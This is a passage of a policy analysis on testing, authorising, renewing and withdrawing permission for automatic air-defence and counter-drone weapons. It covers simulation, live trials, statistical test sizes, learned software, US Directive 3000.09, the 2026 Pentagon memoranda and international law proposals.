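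Simulation lets testers create attacks and equipment faults whenever they want. The most useful kind for this purpose feeds artificial radar data to the weapon's real computer while its usual operators sit at the console. The Department of Defense recommends using the system's actual software where practical and comparing the simulation's results with physical tests. It regards simulation as a complement to live testing and warns that people can rely on it too much.

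A simulation can miss faults that its writer did not think of, such as the Gettysburg's intermittent IFF fault. A simulated IFF system that either worked or did not work would have given the crew no practice with one that worked only some of the time.

A crew can test automatic mode under more realistic conditions by running it at the actual site with the firing circuit disconnected. The system records each moment when it would have fired. This exposes the rule to real birds, local pilots and intermittent radio links, and shows the crew how often they would have had to intervene. To keep the base defended during the test, the crew can instead leave the gun in a mode that needs approval while a second computer applies the automatic rules to the same radar data.

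The main danger is that the weapon may not really be disconnected. Commanders in 2003 relied on putting Patriot launchers on standby, and one misunderstood order undid that precaution. Unplugging the firing circuit is safer than changing a setting. The trial may also provide little evidence about missed attacks, since an enemy might not attack during it.

### Live targets, opponents and crews

Live firing is the only one of these methods that tests the whole sequence, from detecting a target to destroying it. It can reveal a jammed gun, a slow launcher or rounds that land where fishing boats operate.

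Target drones cost money, and range staff usually keep everyone else out of the area for good reason. A gun can therefore hit every target on the range without having to distinguish one from a light aircraft. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to revise its test-safety policies to suit AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly to make testing more efficient. Small uncrewed targets might allow more ambitious trials, including ones where a friendly drone crosses the gun's field of fire.

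Scripted targets also don't look for weaknesses in the defence, as an enemy would. In an opposing-force trial, a separate team studies the defence and tries to beat it. Against the invented coastal gun, the team might fly at 210 km/h, just above the speed limit in the criteria, or approach below the lowest angle at which the barrel can fire. It might also jam the link to the control tower. A good team would then try to make the gun fire when it shouldn't, by using cheap decoys to draw fire towards a friendly drone.

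Such a trial can reveal a weakness that thousands of ordinary flights would never expose. Its results cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in normal use, because the opposing team picks the hardest cases. The trial also depends on the team's assumptions about what the enemy would do, which can be wrong, as when Israeli officers in 2006 thought that Hezbollah had no anti-ship missiles.

The crew needs a separate test. The Department of Defense advises testers of human-on-the-loop systems to check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether people respond effectively. An exercise can go further by giving the crew a faulty authorisation, such as one that lists the wrong firing sector or expired at six that morning. Instructors would then record how long the crew took to notice, whom they told and whether anyone managed to correct the settings.

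At least one version of the exercise should contain an authorisation that is too narrow, to test whether anyone is comparing the weapon's behaviour with what is in the sky. Crews who expect a mistake in the authorisation will read it more carefully than usual, so instructors should also run plenty of exercises in which it is correct.

### Testing again after a change

Any of these tests can go out of date. The Department of Defense's manual tells programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger further testing after a weapon enters service. It gives new sensors, new data feeds and a changing threat as reasons to measure performance again.

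Differential testing is a quick first test for a software update. Testers run the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks and examine every case where the results differ. Suppose two versions of the coastal gun's software make the same decision on 29,988 tracks out of 30,000. An officer can examine the other twelve in a morning. If the new version would fire at four light aircraft that the old one would not have fired at, the update should be postponed.

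This saves a lot of work, but it will not find a mistake both versions make. It also doesn't help when the software stays the same and the enemy buys a faster drone. Testers then need new simulated attackers and probably new live targets. A move to another base requires new traffic recordings, even if the gun, crew and threat are unchanged.

### What a clean trial proves

If a weapon has a fixed probability p of making a mistake in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that it makes no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, roughly 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one in 20 series of n trials would be free of mistakes.

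Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 such trials. The table applies this calculation to a gun near an airfield with 200 flights a day. The last column gives the chance that a rule that wrongly matches one flight in 1,000 would get through the trial without a mistake.

| Clean trials | Failure rates excluded | Time at 200 flights a day | Chance that a one-in-1,000 fault goes unseen |
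|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 10% | 4 hours | 97% |
| 300 | Above 1% | 1.5 days | 74% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 15 days | 5% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 150 days | Practically none |

If the rule wrongly matches even one flight, testers need about 47,000 trials in total, rather than 30,000, to support the same claim of one in 10,000. A corrected rule is a new rule, so testers who fix the mistake should at least run the new version on all the recordings again, even if they are tempted to explain the mistake away and keep the other 29,999 results.

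Testing for missed attacks usually takes fewer trials than testing for wrong engagements, because commanders can accept a higher rate of missed attacks. If a gun destroys 30 target drones out of 30, it probably misses fewer than 10%, so on average no more than one drone in a raid of ten would get through. Many commanders would accept that, but they could not accept a 10% chance of firing at each friendly aircraft, which would mean 20 wrong engagements a day at this airfield. Testing for wrong engagements takes more trials but is cheaper, because friendly aircraft fly past anyway.

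This arithmetic works only if the trials are independent. Thirty thousand flights might be 300 aircraft each flying the same route 100 times. If the rule gives the same result for an aircraft every time, the recording is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and it excludes only rates above about 1%. An unusual type of aircraft could still match the criteria on its first visit.

Testers can also make a recording less reliable as a test by using it too often. If an officer adjusts the speed and height limits until no recorded aircraft matches them, they will get a perfect score partly because he has fitted them to those flights. To prevent this with AI systems, the Department of Defense requires a separate set of test data that testers never share with the developers. A base could similarly set the criteria using recordings from May and test them on recordings from June.

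Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new trials. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine previous results with new ones. If 20,000 aircraft have already passed safely under the same rule at a very similar airfield, it would be wasteful to ignore those results. Someone still has to judge how similar the airfields are, and an officer in a hurry may overestimate the similarity.

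### A million combinations

A large number of trials can still leave out important conditions. Ten such conditions are the target's speed, height and heading, the weather, the light, the state of the IFF system, the state of the tower link, the number of attackers, the amount of civil traffic and the operator's workload. If each has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and testing them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about two years. Real conditions vary in many more ways, and the Department of Defense says the total for an autonomous system could be "billions to trillions of combinations".

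Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of each other condition. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 combinations. At least 16 tests are necessary, and in practice a program can cover all 720 combinations in about 30 tests.

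That is far fewer tests, and the method works well when a fault needs only one or two conditions to appear, but some of the worst failures need more. The loss of the Tornado involved at least three: a silent IFF, a descent towards the battery and a battery cut off from the wider air picture. Any three of the ten conditions have 64 combinations of values. Thirty tests can include at most 30 of these, so more than half are never tested.

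Testers can cover every three-way combination instead, but this takes at least 64 tests and usually more. A sensible compromise is to start with the pairwise set and add combinations from past accidents. Tests at the edges of the criteria also help, because a gun that works correctly at 160 and 240 km/h might still switch between firing and not firing at a drone whose measured speed fluctuates around 200 km/h.

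The 3/n formula does not apply to a pairwise set, because testers choose the cases for variety, not in proportion to how often they occur in real life. Thirty pairwise tests without a failure are good evidence that the gun has no simple fault of the kinds tested, but they are little help in estimating how many student pilots it would fire at in a year.

### Whether anyone can test learned software

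Some critics doubt that testing can make the machine learning in counter-drone systems safe enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in 2026 that learned software fails unpredictably in conditions unlike those in its training data. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, for example, would do worse on pictures of Germany, and it could give wrong answers with high confidence without the operator noticing. The group contrasted such software with Aegis and Patriot, whose written rules engineers can trace.

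The US Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. Its manual on operational testing warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a retrained camera system needs fresh tests even if the data has not changed. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature.

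The contrast with older systems is easy to exaggerate, though. Patriot's written criteria also failed in conditions that the people who wrote them had not properly considered. Engineers could trace the reason, which helped the investigators, but only after Patriot had shot down the Tornado and killed its crew. Written rules have a real advantage only if someone checks them against the local traffic before switching the weapon on.

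One practical answer is to limit what the learned software can do by itself. The coastal gun's other criteria already do this, because the gun cannot fire on the camera's label alone. Testers can replay recorded traffic and assume that the camera is always wrong. Suppose that 60 of 30,000 recorded flights would then have met every condition for firing. Only a correct camera label would keep the gun from firing on those 60. If the camera mislabels 1% of such aircraft, the gun will wrongly engage about one flight in 50,000.

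This also makes the testing easier. Demonstrating a rate of one in 50,000 directly would take about 150,000 error-free flights, but it would take only 300 error-free trials to show that the camera mislabels fewer than 1% of the aircraft that matter. The 300 aircraft have to resemble the 60, so they must be flying low and slowly towards the base, probably in poor light. The camera would score better on pictures of airliners at noon, but the commander would learn very little from that score.

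Engineers can also add a separate, simpler program that monitors the system and blocks unsafe actions, a method called runtime assurance. For example, it could stop the gun from firing into the helicopter corridor, whatever label the camera gives. Because this program follows a few written rules, engineers can test it much more thoroughly than they can test the camera. The Department of Defense warns that defining the boundary between safe and unsafe actions is difficult. If the boundary is drawn too cautiously, the program will also block shots at real attackers.

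The guidebook also recommends certifying autonomous systems for one task at a time, much as armed forces certify people during training. A gun might qualify first for drones that approach over the sea at night, and only later for those that approach over the town. Critics of learned software are probably right that nobody can test it for every place it might go, but a commander who wants to defend one stretch of coast for a week has far less to test.

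### A smaller test office

Officers who write an authorisation need to know where the weapon is weak, and in the United States the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to provide an independent view. The Director's office approves the test plans for major weapons and judges the results. The armed services' own test agencies run most of the trials.

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. He argued in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that some of its functions were redundant and did not help the department to deploy the best systems quickly. Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, although a defence official told DefenseScoop that only 82 civilians and 12 military personnel worked there.

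*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the changes had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported GAO's figures. The testing office's staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, but the number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the programmes no longer overseen had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the loss of scrutiny was smaller than the fall suggests.

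By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster routes for developing weapons. Its staff told GAO that they were covering weapons outside their background and lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. This is especially worrying for automatic defences, because a tester without that expertise could easily miss what happens to a gun when someone jams its link to the control tower. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but did not report a confirmed case.

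Some of the re-testing in Directive 3000.09 also happens only as the test office directs. If its staff do not have time to review an update, fewer weapons may go through the extra tests even though the directive has not changed. Hegseth has defended the wider reforms as a decision to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He has a point when troops have nothing to shoot with, as at Tower 22, but his argument is weaker for automatic fire, because a fault that testers miss during acquisition becomes a risk to pilots during operations.

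In August 2026 the office also restricted its annual reports, including old ones, to people with a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that publishing them helps ensure that critical deficiencies get fixed.

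The official's worry is reasonable for new findings, because a list of conditions in which a radar fails would help an attacker. It is a weaker reason to hide reports that anyone could have copied years ago. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has already put copies of the annual reports and oversight lists online. Losing access to future findings matters more, especially for allied officers who operate American weapons and may not have the card needed for access.

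### Tying an authorisation to its tests

An authorisation that depends on tests could expire when those tests stop being valid. The order for the coastal gun might name the software version, the settings file, the types of drone in the trial and the traffic recordings that support it. If any of these changed, the gun would again need approval for each shot until somebody repeated the relevant tests.

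If this rule suspended the authorisation after every minor update, commanders would soon sign waivers out of habit, since suppliers may send such updates every few weeks. It would be better to match the response to the change. For a small update, replaying the recordings overnight might be enough if the new version made the same decisions as the old one. A new kind of attack drone would need more testing. The order could also make automatic mode lapse when air traffic reaches a set limit, such as 50% more flights than in the recordings.

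People who want a test to succeed should not run it. The Department of Defense recommends simulations that the government owns and runs separately from the developer. On a base, an officer from another unit could choose the test cases and keep them secret from the officer who set the criteria. Independent testers should still talk to operators, because an outsider who has never worked a night shift at the gun may test the wrong things. CNAS wants programme offices to talk to testers and operators early and often, because a system can score well on technical measures and still perform badly in operations.

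Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. Suppliers would have to document how they tested the system, what data they used and how it is known to fail. This would give commanders useful information, and suppliers have the strongest reason to cooperate before they have been paid. But certification could only supplement local testing, not replace it, because nobody can test a permission to fire before the base, the traffic and the crew are known.

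Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss. The Department of Defense tells testers to support automatic alerts, ways to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode, and timely detection of changes in the data a system receives. The coastal gun could count friendly aircraft that met all but one of the criteria. If there are normally three a week, random variation would produce ten or more in only about one week in 900. A week with ten is a good reason to look for a cause, such as a new flying school, before the gun fires at anyone.

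The same log should include attackers that the gun failed to engage. Otherwise the commander will see evidence only of mistaken shots and near misses, and each review will tend to narrow the criteria. After several reviews, the gun might be nearly useless against drones, even though it poses very little danger to student pilots.

### When an attack may come tonight

The obvious objection to testing first is that an enemy may attack before the tests finish. In its 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon tries to save time partly by reusing earlier test results. Delay does put people at risk, but testers seldom have to count the resulting casualties because others report them.

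Suppose that automatic mode would stop two more attack drones a month than a crew approving each shot. A trial of 30,000 flights at the airfield would take 150 days and let ten extra drones through, which is hard to justify. But if the commander skips the trial and the rule wrongly matches one flight in 1,000, the gun will engage about 30 friendly aircraft in the same period. A 15-day trial has a 95% chance of exposing a rule that bad, and would let only one extra drone through. If the base already has recordings of 3,000 flights, the staff might be able to run the same test on them in an evening.

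The commander can also reduce the need for testing by removing the friendly traffic. If he expects a raid tonight, he could ask the airfield to close from dusk to dawn, and he could limit automatic fire to the seaward side and to periods of attack warning. The staff would check the rules for conflicts, replay whatever recordings they have and make sure that the stop switch works. They would still know little about how the gun behaves in a busy sky, but they would not need to know that while the airfield was closed. If medical helicopters use the airfield, closing it may be impossible. Those flights would then need a protected corridor, and somebody would have to test that the gun does not fire into it.

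The authorisation should lapse when the airfield reopens in the morning. The gun can then go back to needing approval for each shot while a second computer records what the gun would have done in automatic mode. The commander can widen the permission as the evidence accumulates.

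## Rules for approving, renewing and withdrawing authorisations

The commander in that example let automatic mode lapse in the morning because he knew the airfield was about to reopen. Hardly any published rule would have required this. Governments have written at length about who may approve an automatic weapon, but much less about how long permission to use it lasts, who must review that permission and who can withdraw it.

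### Weapons that skip the senior review

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The directive exempts most supervised defences of ships and bases from these approvals.

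The Department of Defense created this exemption in 2012 for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that are very fast or large enough to overwhelm the defences. The 2023 text keeps the core of the exemption but changes its exact scope.

| Question | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Where may the exempt weapon be? | Defending a crewed base locally, or aboard the crewed ship or vehicle it defends | The same, or elsewhere on a network |
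| May it defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels? | Only after senior review | Yes, if they are deployed on operations |
| What may it select as a target? | Anything except people | Equipment ("materiel") only |
| Can the deputy secretary waive the senior review? | Yes, in urgent need, but not the legal review that goes with it | Yes, in urgent need, though a separate clause still requires a legal review |

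The network clause matters for counter-drone defence because a gun run from a distant control room may have nobody on site who can disable it. Scharre was reassured by the presence of such a person.

The clause on uncrewed vessels is harder to defend. The rest of the exemption for supervised weapons covers only fast or overwhelming attacks, where the shortage of time is a strong argument for automatic fire, but this clause has no such condition. In the earlier busy-sky example with ten missiles, automatic mode was worth its risks only if a missed attack was at least 1.8 times as bad as a wrong engagement. Few people would say that losing a boat with nobody aboard is worse than shooting down an occupied aircraft. The Pentagon probably included the clause because there is no crew to approve a shot and an enemy can jam the boat's radio link, but jamming also cuts off the supervisor whom the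 exemption requires.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying a weapon. Before development and again before fielding, officials are supposed to record why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. Commanders also need senior approval to use the weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover. For example, a commander who wanted a base's anti-drone gun to fire automatically at people climbing the fence would need approval from Washington.

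The directive has a fairly good rule about outdated approvals for weapons that do go through the senior review. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, differ substantially from what the officials approved. Before the weapon is fielded, the officials must also confirm that somebody is monitoring changes in its surroundings, data and use.

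Exempt weapons don't go through senior review, so there is no review to repeat when a ship with a Phalanx gun sails from mid-ocean into a crowded strait. The only relevant duty is the service's general duty to watch for changes that call for more tests. Three officials in Washington could not usefully check every speed limit on every ship, but the directive doesn't clearly give that job to anyone else.

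The directive requires a weapon to complete each engagement within the period and area that the commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator. This rule limits a single engagement, which may last seconds, but not how long the gun may remain in automatic mode, which may be weeks. The 2012 version mentioned only the period, not the area.

The 2012 directive would lapse in November 2022 unless officials reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. The Pentagon therefore considered an expiry date worthwhile for a policy document, but it did not require one for permission to fire.

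### People as targets

Under both versions of the directive, weapons that select people as targets have to go through the senior review, because the exemption for supervised defences does not cover them. Neither version bans these weapons.

The exclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003 were both "materiel", and so is an airliner. The rule would keep an exempt gun from selecting a man on the beach as a target, but not from selecting the aircraft that the student pilot is flying over him. Protection for people in aircraft and boats has to come from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the identification criteria.

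### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a note to clients by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As far as news coverage shows, no revised directive had been published by early December.

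The memorandum says little about what the revision should contain, except that it should keep up with AI, respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of faster adoption. That policy also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human-on-the-loop weapon could meet that definition, and arguably a weapon whose operator can act only after the first wrong shot could too.

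The White House also wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from secretly changing a gun's software while the old authorisation remained in force. The supplier also could not switch off a faulty version by itself, so someone in the military would have to be ready to do that quickly.

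An annual review would improve on a directive that has stood since 2023, though Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy might be outdated within six months (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the review would cover only the policy, so a gun's settings could go unexamined for years even if officials kept the directive up to date.

Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the Pentagon will write new rules without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz is less worried. He co-wrote the nine-country experiment on identifying aircraft and was given the job of updating the directive in 2022. He told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to pass a law requiring human judgement over the use of force.

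A defence official told the same outlet that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, that is wrong, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it exempts many such weapons from its strictest review. The colonel at the counter-drone office made the same mistake in 2021. If the officials revising the directive still believe this, they may see little need for rules for shots that nobody approves.

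The Pentagon had meanwhile approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg News obtained a copy, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and looks ahead to systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

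In reply, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This might be literally true if "AI" excludes the rule-based software in Patriot and Phalanx, but it would mislead anyone asking whether American weapons can fire without approval. The doctrine mostly concerns planned attacks, so its direct effect on a ship's defences may be small. The public cannot check this because the newest public edition is from 2018.

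The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. According to NOTUS, it would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. The ban on using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" has attracted more attention, but the draft does not define those levels.

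Incident reports would probably be more useful for standing authorisations if "incident" includes near misses like those involving the Patriot missile system in 2003, and if supervised defences count as fully autonomous.

### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

American commanders received broader permission to stop drones over their bases before the Pentagon sped up its approvals. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth signed a policy that replaced about ten older memoranda, described as outdated and inadequate, according to the Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department, and C-UAS means counter-drone systems.)

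Smith (2026) reports in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* that the old guidance tied defensive action strictly to a base's boundary. The new guidance lets commanders act over a wider area, because a drone can film a base without crossing its fence. Service secretaries decide which sites to cover and may delegate that decision to the service chiefs. Commanders had 60 days to issue local procedures.

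This corrected an outdated permission that allowed too little, and it seems justified. It also moved the action into airspace where a base commander has less control over who is flying. Whether a particular permission is over-broad now depends largely on the local procedures, and it is unclear whether 60 days is enough time to write them well.

The memorandum of 28 September 2026 gave every approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and a route for appeals, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. If an approving official does not act within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while others complete the paperwork.

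Time-limited approval is the closest these American policies come to a permission that expires. But it is still approval to field the weapon, and it is limited because documentation is unfinished, not because traffic or the threat might change. The published accounts don't describe what happens when the time runs out, and the limit has little effect if officials simply extend it.

Officials must also accept relevant clearances from other services and agencies. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This will prevent a lot of duplicated work on questions such as whether a launcher is safe to handle or whether a battery might catch fire.

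Reusing another commander's clearance is less safe when it comes to what the weapon might hit. As ExecutiveGov describes the rule, one commander's clearance helps others who face the same *threat*. But the risk of a wrong engagement also depends on friendly air traffic, so a clearance from a base with little traffic may not suit a busier one. Officials could avoid this problem by treating heavier friendly traffic as a material change, and the published accounts mention nothing that would prevent them.

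Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. The task force's spokesman told Vincent that the memorandum treats administrative delay as a risk (*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). Under the corrected copy of 5 November, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

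The correction mostly concerned the role of lawyers. The first version had said that a deputy general counsel for uncrewed-systems programmes would coordinate legal help and assist with a review before fielding. Vincent found that the corrected version removed both statements and directed the services to send completed legal reviews to the general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The services still carry out the reviews, but they now pass them through an organisation whose declared aim is to remove barriers. This could speed up the process without harm, or it could discourage lawyers from raising awkward questions.

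None of this changes the rules for using the weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, which carried the official release, also reports that the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that federal agencies signed an agreement in November to act against unauthorised drones.

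### Who checks afterwards

A rule that authorisations must be reviewed needs staff to carry out the reviews. GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps programmes follow the department's own guidelines, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO also found that a council on the same subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

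GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when it may be reasonable not to know. But nobody can renew a permission sensibly without data from the weapon in use, and the monitoring to collect it is easiest to arrange early.

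The Pentagon's inspector general may reveal more about counter-drone weapons. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) announced a study, starting in April, of how far the services follow the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using these systems. It would be useful if the inspectors also compared the systems' settings at a few bases with the traffic nearby.

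A new headquarters may take over some of this work. The Pentagon wants an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the Senate's draft bill includes a similar command with its own authority over operational testing, though the final law may leave it out. Specialist testers would be welcome after the cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office, but they would be less independent if they worked for the commander whose success depended on fielding the weapons.

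### Britain's debate about machines choosing targets

In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. The Russian news site 72news.ru relayed this in one line of *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, which is weak evidence of what ministers intend. Since 2022 Britain's published position has been that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have human involvement appropriate to the context.

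The word "involved" could mean approving every shot, supervising, or setting the criteria a week earlier. Lord Astor's 2014 assurance about Phalanx was similarly ambiguous. If a machine that picks out an incoming rocket is "choosing a target", Britain accepted machines doing this years ago with Phalanx's automatic mode.

People who favour a change can point to that record, and to raids too large for a crew to handle one target at a time. Opponents can reply that a rocket in flight is unusually easy to identify and has nobody inside, so the precedent is weak evidence about firing on a vehicle on a road. Both sides would learn more from a published list of the targets, areas and periods for which British commanders may authorise automatic fire than from another statement about human involvement.

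### International law and the proposed limits

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state to decide whether international law would prohibit, in some or all circumstances, the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, buys or adopts. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but its directives require legal reviews of new and modified autonomous weapons.

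The reviewers consider how the state expects to use the weapon. That expectation may hold for decades for an ordinary rifle, but for an automatic gun it includes assumptions about traffic and targets that could be wrong within a year. Arguably, switching a gun from manual to automatic, or aiming it at a new class of target, is a new method of warfare and needs a new review. The article does not settle this, set a date for another review, or require states to publish their conclusions.

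In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, asked states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. They would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

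The authorisation for the invented coastal gun already has limits of all four kinds, but two of the ICRC's suggested restrictions would be harder to meet. One is to use these weapons only where no civilians are present. The airfield and the fishing fleet would make that impossible on most nights, and many other bases that need defending would have similar difficulty because they are near towns.

The other limit is to confine the weapons to targets that are military by nature. A missile meets that test, but a hobby drone carrying a grenade is a military target because of how someone is using it. If states applied the limit strictly, it might exclude some of the most common threats to a base. If they relaxed it to cover anything used for an attack, they would again be relying on a computer to recognise hostile intent.

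Government experts discuss such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In 2023 they concluded that states should, when necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. In September 2026 they agreed on a set of elements for a possible international instrument. A two-year mandate for further work followed on 21 November.

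Elements for an instrument are not legally binding. Even if the further work produces a treaty on schedule, states would still have to ratify it, so commanders will probably work under existing law and national rules until at least the end of 2028.

### Speed, expiry and treaties

Advocates of faster delegation can cite Tower 22, which had asked for a weapon that could shoot down drones and been refused. The September memorandum on counter-drone approvals requires an official who refuses such a request to sign his reasons and send them to people who might overrule him. Accident investigators always identify the officer who fired wrongly but often miss the official who delayed a defence. Vague or conflicting orders can also make a commander hold fire when he is entitled to shoot, so replacing ten memoranda with one may itself save lives.

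This is a strong argument for quick decisions and clear authority, but a weaker one for broad or permanent permission. Tower 22 lacked such weapons mainly because they were scarce, and an authorisation would not have supplied more.

The main reason to make permissions narrow and have them expire is to limit how long a mistake lasts. Suppose an assumption behind a rule fails at a random time and nobody notices until the next renewal. The mistake then lasts, on average, half the interval between renewals. If there are 200 friendly flights a day and the rule now wrongly matches one in 10,000, yearly renewal puts an average of about 36,500 flights at risk and leads to about 3.7 wrong engagements. Weekly renewal reduces those averages to 700 flights and 0.07 wrong engagements.

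Busy officers will not catch the problem every time. If they notice it at only one weekly renewal in four, it lasts an average of 24.5 days and causes about 0.5 wrong engagements, which is still much better than a yearly check that always catches it. The advantage disappears if officers sign renewals without thinking about them.

Expiry also creates a risk, because an officer may forget to renew the authorisation on the night of an attack. If the gun then shuts down, people could die. If it goes back to needing approval for each shot, the crew loses less protection. They might lose almost none against slow drones arriving one at a time, but could lose a lot against a fast missile. That is a reason to give a ship at sea a longer authorisation than a base beside an airfield, and to warn the crew well before it lapses.

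Supporters of a treaty worry instead that national rules are easy to change. A president can order a revision in 90 days, and the Pentagon rewrote its targeting doctrine without telling the public. National rules also don't bind other countries. If two rival ships are both in automatic mode, each captain's safety depends partly on the other's settings. NDTV reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons and has called them "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant".

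A total ban on machines selecting targets would prohibit the ship defences for which the case for automatic fire is strongest, though most serious proposals, including the ICRC's, leave room for them. Verification is a bigger obstacle, because a gun in automatic mode looks just like one in manual, and a crew can change the setting as soon as an inspector leaves. States might make more progress by agreeing to report wrong engagements and to tell each other by radio when ships are operating in automatic mode, although a navy would hesitate to reveal to an enemy when its defences were slower than usual.

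### Taking permission away

Most of these rules deal with approval at the start.

| Rule or proposal | Who approves | Time limit | What prompts another look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, exempt defences | Ordinary acquisition officials | None stated | Changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests |
| Directive 3000.09, other autonomous weapons | Three senior officials, twice | None stated | A substantial change in software, mission, place, targets or countermeasures |
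| Counter-drone memorandum | Whoever owns each approval | Possible for interim approvals | A material change that creates a new safety risk |
| Senate draft bill | Leaves this largely to the Pentagon | None reported | Incident reports to Congress |
| Article 36 | The state acquiring the weapon | None stated | A new weapon, means or method |
| ICRC proposal | The state using the weapon | Limited duration of use | A supervisor who can intervene |

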